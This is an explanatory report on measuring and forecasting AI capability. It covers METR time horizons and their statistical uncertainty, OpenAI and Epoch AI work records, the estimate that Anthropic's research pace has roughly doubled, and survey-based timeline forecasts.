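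An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. This might happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. The effect would have to be large to matter. Growth in horizons from 1 minute to 10 hours is 9.2 doublings. If the strong testers took half as long as ordinary ones on the longest tasks, the true growth would be 10.2 doublings, and the doubling time would be 10% shorter. Replacing part of the task suite in January changed the doubling time since 2023 by twice as much.

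### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

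A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours at which the earlier suite became unreliable. The figure fits the earlier trend. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months, and ARC Prize reported on GPT-6 Astra in September. But the two horizons come from different suites, and the January change of suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

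Longer tasks solve saturation but make it harder to measure how long people take. Few people will spend a week on a test task, and METR would have to pay several of them to get a reliable average. If researchers' guesses are again mostly within a factor of four of the true length, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 to 160 hours, although averaging over many tasks reduces random errors.

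METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, which matters for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff rated none of the designs as useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results can't be converted into hours in the usual way, because estimating a time horizon requires both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. The data give no upper bound on the horizon if the model passes nearly every task, and no lower bound if it fails every task. The judgement tasks show that a one-week horizon on software does not extend to all of an AI researcher's work, but they don't show how far behind the models are.

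Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the move toward more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Criticisms of the chart

Critics have objected to the number of tasks, the choice of curve, the 50% standard, and the tasks and people that METR used.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that part of the original chart was based on only 14 samples. With 14 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 13 percentage points. At a slope of 0.56, an error that large changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 2.6.

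The essay also shows that the logistic curve fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results poorly. METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, yet the model solved almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and these failures lowered the whole curve. The objection to the fit is sound, but the estimated horizon changed only from 56 minutes to 60 when METR added 73 tasks and removed 15.

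Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of these estimates is the 50% standard, because success half the time is a low bar and reliability is the central problem of current AI. He also disputes the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because the task suite could still measure the model at 80% or 95% success.

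Marcus is right about the 80% success rate, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, a length at which the suite has many more tasks. Horizons at much higher success rates are hard to measure. In the example with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 12 seconds, and a single faulty task could change it greatly. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

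*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on average tasks of a certain length, a 99% chance on easy ones and a 17% chance on hard ones. If the three kinds are equally common, it solves only 65% of tasks of that length. At 50%, the two definitions agree because easy and hard tasks balance out. This is a good technical reason to compare models by their 50% horizons, even though few employers would accept a 50% success rate.

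In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the complaint about tasks, noting that computers score them automatically, that they involve no other people or AI agents, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR also states that its testers know less about each task than a person who does similar work every day. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster, and compares the chart with company work records in which task lengths are far shorter. If specialists were ten times faster on every task, a 12-hour horizon would be 1.2 hours of their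 time, but the doubling time would not change.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found a weak relationship for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a time horizon would be too uncertain to be useful even if it were estimated from thousands of tasks.

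METR's staff have warned against reading too much into single estimates. After the result for Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee explains that the evidence showed the model was better than its predecessors but not how much better.

One model can be ahead of another even when their intervals overlap, as those for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 do between 5 and 12 hours. The models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them directly cancels much of their shared error, as pairing does when people and models answer the same questions. Opus 4.5 had an imperfect record on six of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them and the same on the sixth. Redrawing the same tasks for both models in every round of the bootstrap would give an interval for the ratio of their horizons, which would show more clearly than two separate intervals whether one model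 is ahead.

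## Records of AI performance in real work

Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. In July, METR noted that most AI research benchmarks have no human baseline, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours, and that agents may solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. Companies' records of their own AI agents cover work that employees wanted done rather than contrived tasks. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, nobody times a person on the same tasks, and it is often unclear whether the agent succeeded.

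### OpenAI's task records

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for the research tasks that its staff had handed to coding agents.

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that success means the agent finished without human intervention. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes how the company first estimated success rates. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It has since updated the method, but success and task length are both still estimates.

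Leaving out uncertain outcomes can substantially change the measured success rate. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the remaining tasks, the rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Classifier errors can also distort the trend. If the classifier mislabeled one in ten failures as successes and one in ten successes as failures, a measured rise from 23% to 46% would correspond to a true rise from 16% to 45%, so the true rate would have nearly tripled instead of doubling.

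Success rates varied more between types of work than between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

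OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If an agent's work is 20% monitoring and 80% code for running models, its overall success rate is 36% at the rates above. If monitoring rises to 60% of the work, the overall rate rises to 57%, although the agent has not improved at either task. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Calculating success separately for each type of work and weighting the types by their March shares would remove much of this effect.

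Agents can be useful without completing tasks unaided. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate that allows such help would be more than twice as high as one that doesn't. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model combined with a mid-career engineer's help, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

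These records also help readers interpret OpenAI's claim in September that it had reached its milestone of an automated "research intern". The company defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows human help and sets no success rate. For the same reasons, readers can infer little from the milestone about how reliable the system is.

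### From success rates to time horizons

The calculation below converts OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons. It places each band at its midpoint on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

| Month | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.00 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 0.66 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. But the 80% horizons are extrapolations, because they are far shorter than any task in the two bands. If agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been 9 minutes.

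Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used OpenAI's monthly records to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The two-point calculation gives the same figure without this adjustment, so the exact agreement is partly luck. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from that chart.

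### How large is the gap between benchmarks and work?

Naam compares these horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each increase of about five ECI points. Naam uses this pattern to estimate horizons for newer models. The estimates are about nine hours, which is 33 times the horizon from OpenAI's records, and about six hours, which is 41 times the horizon from Google's. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

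The conversion from index points to hours explains little of the gap. Nine hours is just over one doubling, or about six index points, above the four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. If a doubling takes seven points, the gap with OpenAI's records shrinks from 33-fold to 26-fold, and if it takes four, the gap grows to 40-fold. The gap could be even larger, because in METR's analysis of its own method, reasonable changes to the success curve raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

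The choice of human reference group matters much more. Naam treats the company records as describing experts in their own field, who might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. With a tenfold difference, a task that METR would list at 160 minutes could count as a 16-minute task at OpenAI, and the two gaps would shrink to about 3-fold and 4-fold. If experts are three times faster, gaps of 11-fold and 14-fold remain. Timing both groups on a sample of real requests would settle much of this question.

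Ambiguous requests have an especially large effect on 80% horizons. Suppose nobody could complete 10% of the requests as written. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others. With a slope of 0.66, this would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its value for solvable requests. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent could reach 80% only by completing all the others. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and Naam reports that its uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions. But no one has given the same requests to people, who might also fail a fifth of them if they couldn't ask questions.

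How researchers choose tasks could also shorten the 80% horizon. If they do the easiest short tasks themselves, the short tasks they give to an agent will be unusually awkward. If they also withhold long tasks they expect an agent to fail, the long tasks in the record will be unusually suitable for agents. Both habits flatten the success curve, and on a flatter curve the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

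The gap is smaller at 50% success, where the reported horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's October figures. A tenfold difference in human speed would reduce this gap to less than twofold. The comparison is rough because it combines a news report about METR's new task suite with a curve drawn through two points.

Naam is right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of task they can safely hand to an agent. The figures of 33 and 41 are much less certain than they look, because the difference between human reference groups alone could account for most of either gap. The evidence that the gap is growing also depends on which success rate is used. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. However, the 50% horizon calculated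 above more than doubled between March and October.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in November 2026. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard on any task.

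These results are compatible because a report can earn partial credit toward an average score without meeting the standard. It could earn 82% for sound data and clear charts and still be unusable because it misses the main finding. The true success rate is also uncertain, even though the trial recorded zero successes. If a model fails all of ten independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

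The conclusion again depended on the human standard used. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor but not the level it expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have roughly equal scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but they were 17 points apart in the trial on Epoch AI's own work.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace of progress?

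Work records can also be evidence that a company has reached a threshold it set for itself. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. The data included unreleased models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to findings quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential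 RSI in 2027*. METR also considered other evidence, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes, so its interval extends further above the estimate than below it, like the intervals for crossing points. The estimate also depends on the choice of models and methods. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

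OpenAI's record shows a smaller change. Its internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. However, the two figures cover overlapping periods and may not include the same models.

Employees' impressions suggest a much bigger effect than the benchmarks do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates can even be wrong about the direction of the effect. In a 2025 randomized trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly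 since then, but that doesn't make self-reports more accurate. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, the wording of its questions and the coarseness of its answers. Faster work on individual tasks also may not speed up research by the same amount, because research can depend on slower steps such as waiting for experiments.

### Why the interval doesn't settle the question

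An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it does not show whether Anthropic had crossed its line. The whole interval would have to be above 2 to show that it had, or below 2 to show that it had not. If the true figure is 1.9, the interval would have to be about six times narrower to exclude 2, which would take roughly 37 times as much independent data. Anthropic releases only a few models a year, so more benchmark scores are unlikely to settle the question soon.

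According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated publicly in August, before METR's assessment, that AI had accelerated its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the public wording made the result sound more definite than it was.

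A probability of having crossed the line would be more useful than a yes or no. Calculating it takes more than a confidence interval, because it also requires a prior probability for each possible rate of progress and a judgement about how much weight each analysis deserves. The table gives rough results for three readings, treating each estimate as the median of a lognormal distribution.

| Reading | Central estimate | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
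|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 1.9 | about 40% |
| METR's overall judgement | 2.0 | about 50% |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | about 4% |

Ord, a philosopher, argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves an acceleration of about 1.4. The table assumes that this estimate has the same relative uncertainty as the first. The three chances differ mainly because the readings measure different trends, and the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for that difference.

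The probability also depends on whether the line measures all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to double it, and the chance in the first row would fall from 40% to 20%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, but other inputs, such as staff, remain possible causes.

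A precise definition would also state whether the line refers to a yearly average or to the current rate. If the pace rose steadily over the year from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, the average would be 1.9, below the line, even though the company would have been moving at more than twice the old pace for the last five months.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate and argue about Ord's correction, but they largely have to trust METR for the overall judgement. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously, though METR warns that much of this evidence has several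 plausible interpretations.

The hidden evidence should raise a reader's estimate that Anthropic crossed the line to the extent that the evidence would be more likely after a crossing than without one. A reader who starts at 40% should move to 67% if the evidence would be three times as likely after a crossing, but should stay at 40% if it would be equally likely either way. METR could help by publishing one probability of crossing based only on the public evidence and another based on everything it saw. Readers could then see how much the redacted material changed METR's view without learning what it contained.

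Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

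Others gave firmer answers. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had probably already crossed the line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR's formal position was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the line, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

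A company can act before it is sure that it has crossed a warning line. If preparing too late would be four times as bad as preparing too early, it should act once the probability of having crossed exceeds 20%. The estimates of 40% and 50% are well above that threshold, and Ord's reading is well below it.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on the current pace of progress and its expectations for its next models. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't show that the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it.

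## Forecasts and surveys of capability milestones

Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a capability milestone by extending a measured trend, by asking people for their judgement, or by combining the two. The estimate also depends on how the forecaster defines the milestone and on who decides whether it has been reached.

### Turning a trend into a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is

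time = doubling time × log2(target / current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In February 2026, METR's fitted success curve gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would require a horizon 13.3 times as long, or 3.74 doublings. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, 3.74 doublings would take 333 days. Counting from the model's release in early February, a model would reach 160 hours in early January 2027.

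The horizon's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's data support more than one doubling time. The table gives the wait in days for each combination.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 438 | 333 | 114 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 644 | 490 | 167 |
| Seven months (METR's original trend) | 1,042 | 792 | 271 |

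These dates range from the end of May 2026 to December 2028. Rounding also affects them. METR's January figure for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, which it also describes as seven months. Using 196 days instead of seven months makes the middle date in the last row two months earlier.

If the estimate of the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. Some forecasts use a target of 125 years of human work, or about 250,000 working hours, which is 14.3 doublings from 12 hours. Reaching it would take 3.5 years at 89 days per doubling and 8.3 years at seven months per doubling. At the faster rate, the uncertainty interval for the starting horizon still corresponds to less than a year. Forecasts for distant targets therefore depend mostly on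 the doubling time and on whether it stays constant.

METR did not publish an interval for its 89-day doubling time. On its older task suite, the estimate for the same period was 109 days, which would put the 160-hour crossing 74 days later. For models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so going from 12 hours to 160 hours would take between 400 and 602 days.

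Starting from the newest record can also make the forecast date too early, because the record may be partly due to luck. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. At 89 days per doubling, it would have been only 1.6 times as high. Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Forecasters can avoid basing the date on one lucky measurement by starting from the fitted trend line instead.

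GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, has a reported horizon of about 40 hours, which allows a rough check of the three doubling times in the table. Seven months after Opus 4.6, they would have given horizons of about 62, 36 and 24 hours, so the middle one came closest. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 160 hours around April 2027, three months after the January date. The comparison is loose because METR measured the two models on different task suites.

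### How the curve's shape changes the date

A constant doubling time assumes that progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption with item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian used. It fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. The curves predicted held-out results about equally well but gave very different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month, and for when it would reach 125 years.

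| Shape of the trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

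For the 125-year target, the straight line's central date lies outside the interval for the accelerating curve. Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A forecaster who gave all four shapes equal weight would also have to assign a probability of nearly a quarter to the target never being crossed, so the result would resemble an open-ended Fieller interval.

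The analysis included an even more extreme curve, in which ability becomes infinite on a specific date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about whether such a date exists.

METR defends the exponential trend as a much better fit to the data from 2019 to March 2025 than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve. It considers an S-shaped curve a poor choice because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. These reasons support the exponential as a description of the past, but they are weaker support for extending it years ahead, because growth since 2024 has already been faster than the older trend.

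The dates in the table appear to count a month as about 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours. At the straight-line doubling time of 4.3 months, this difference shifts the dates by about nine months.

A disagreement about 80% horizons has a larger effect. The analysis put the chance of success on a randomly chosen task far lower than METR's figures imply, which made its 80% horizons about a tenth as long as METR's. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model whose 80% horizons were twice METR's, and suggested that the difference might come from how the models treat guessed human completion times. The two models' 80% horizons therefore differ by a factor of 20 on the same data, which is 4.3 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress.

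### Turning a scaling law into a date

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, used training loss instead of time horizons. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that the method estimates how much scientific text a judge would have to read to be 90% sure that an AI had written it. If the judge would need more than the length of a typical paper, the method assumes the AI is as competent as a human scientist.

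In theory, the removable loss in a scaling law equals the average evidence per token that the text came from the model. A judge who starts from even odds needs 2.2 units of evidence, on the same logarithmic scale as the loss, to be 90% sure. If the removable loss is 0.01 per token, a perfect judge needs about 220 tokens, and halving the removable loss doubles that number. Epoch AI then allowed for human judges being slower than perfect ones, calculated the necessary training computation from Hoffmann's scaling law, and projected when developers could afford it. It estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

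Convergence Analysis found that the forecast was sensitive to the required length of convincing text and to the allowance for slow judges, neither of which anyone had measured. The forecast is sensitive because scaling laws have shallow slopes. With a slope of 0.155, as for the invented method A, requiring ten times as much convincing text multiplies the computation needed by 2.8 million. Hoffmann's law has a similar slope. Epoch AI intended its forecasting method more as a theoretical framework than as a precise forecast, and regarded its estimate of the computation needed as an upper bound, because AI could transform science without imitating scientists perfectly.

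### How wording changes survey answers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost identical. The first was unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

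Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. The order of the questions may have contributed to this gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs and named one that they expected to be among the last automated, which would have brought hard cases to mind. Researchers' answers also tended to imply later dates when they were asked for the probability by a given year than when they were asked for the year matching a given probability.

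A single median hides all this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead. Its summary of the survey, which covers tasks and occupations together, gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines its milestone in much more detail. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay the date, as would a company's decision to keep its best system private.

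In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance of reaching this milestone before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, was 2047.

The experts' dates for this kind of AI, including a 50% chance by 2050, apply only if it arrives this century. Their median probability of that is 80%. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

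The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses narrower milestones. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to a later update, the group's model uses METR's horizons to set how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) this milestone requires. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR had a new task suite for measuring horizons.

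In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened its forecasts again. Every forecaster in the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed strongly influenced them, and Zvi reports that it shortened many other people's timelines too.

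Different definitions can explain much of the gap between 2027 for AI researchers and 2050 for every non-physical occupation. They can't explain the gap between 2050 and the group's forecast for virtually all tasks, a milestone that requires at least as much ability as the panel's. Commercial release, the cost limit and the need for the panel to agree might add a few years, but not twenty. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel also answered about six months earlier, before most of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts in November.

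Forecast dates can differ just as widely when the required reliability differs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. A forecast for "a year of software work" therefore means very little without a success rate and a description of the work.

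### Who decides whether it happened

In late 2025, Nikola informally polled METR staff about what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Interpolating between these averages on a log scale gives a median of about 22 hours.

These chances applied only if METR reported a result comparable to its existing metric. The respondents gave only about a 60% chance that the question would resolve unambiguously, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. The probability that METR would report a comparable horizon above 32 hours was therefore about 0.60 × 0.29, or 17%.

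The probability that a model would actually have a horizon above 32 hours ranged from 17%, if none of the ambiguous outcomes involved such a horizon, to 57%, if all of them did. High horizons should be more common among the ambiguous outcomes, because METR was most likely to lose its ability to measure horizons if models improved quickly. Someone who read the 29% as a forecast of AI ability would have missed this uncertainty.

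The doubts were justified, because the old suite became saturated and the reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra comes from a new one. If the new suite counts as comparable, that figure exceeds both thresholds. Otherwise, the question remains unresolved. A forecaster can avoid such disputes by stating in advance how the forecast will be resolved if the test changes, for example by naming a successor suite or a judge.

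In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon still works for tasks of several weeks or more. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging task, but a large team can divide a year-long software project into many smaller jobs. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size. A criterion of 125 years of human work might then describe a coordination problem instead of a single very long task. Cotra thinks such division probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

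Asking a panel to decide avoids the need for a perfect test, but the results can be misread in another way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected because it presented answers to a question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 as the probabilities of those scenarios. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. Someone certain that progress will be slow may still expect 20% of the panel to choose a faster scenario. In the 2026 survey, the institute instead used the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel would agree that the milestone had been reached.

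Companies' predictions often lack any criteria for judging whether they came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write its own definition of "powerful AI" before it could test Anthropic's prediction, which it gave about a 6% chance. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says intermediate predictions would have helped readers see earlier whether the forecast was on course. Even when criteria are precise, some people look for loopholes, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as a constant problem on prediction markets.

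### How past forecasts did

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. The 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but probably around 40 hours. On 5 March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

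The two forecasts correspond closely to different trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when Cotra made the first one. Extending that from its release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives the following:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 20 hours |
| 131 days | 40 hours |
| 89 days | 110 hours |

Cotra's January median was slightly above the slow trend, the 80th percentile matched the middle trend, and the March guess matched the fast trend. The reported figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is at the upper end of the January interval. It is well below the March guess, though newer models have since appeared and Cotra was guessing about horizons that METR might be unable to measure. An interval from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss the outcome 40% of the time, so a result at its edge does not suggest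 a bad forecast.

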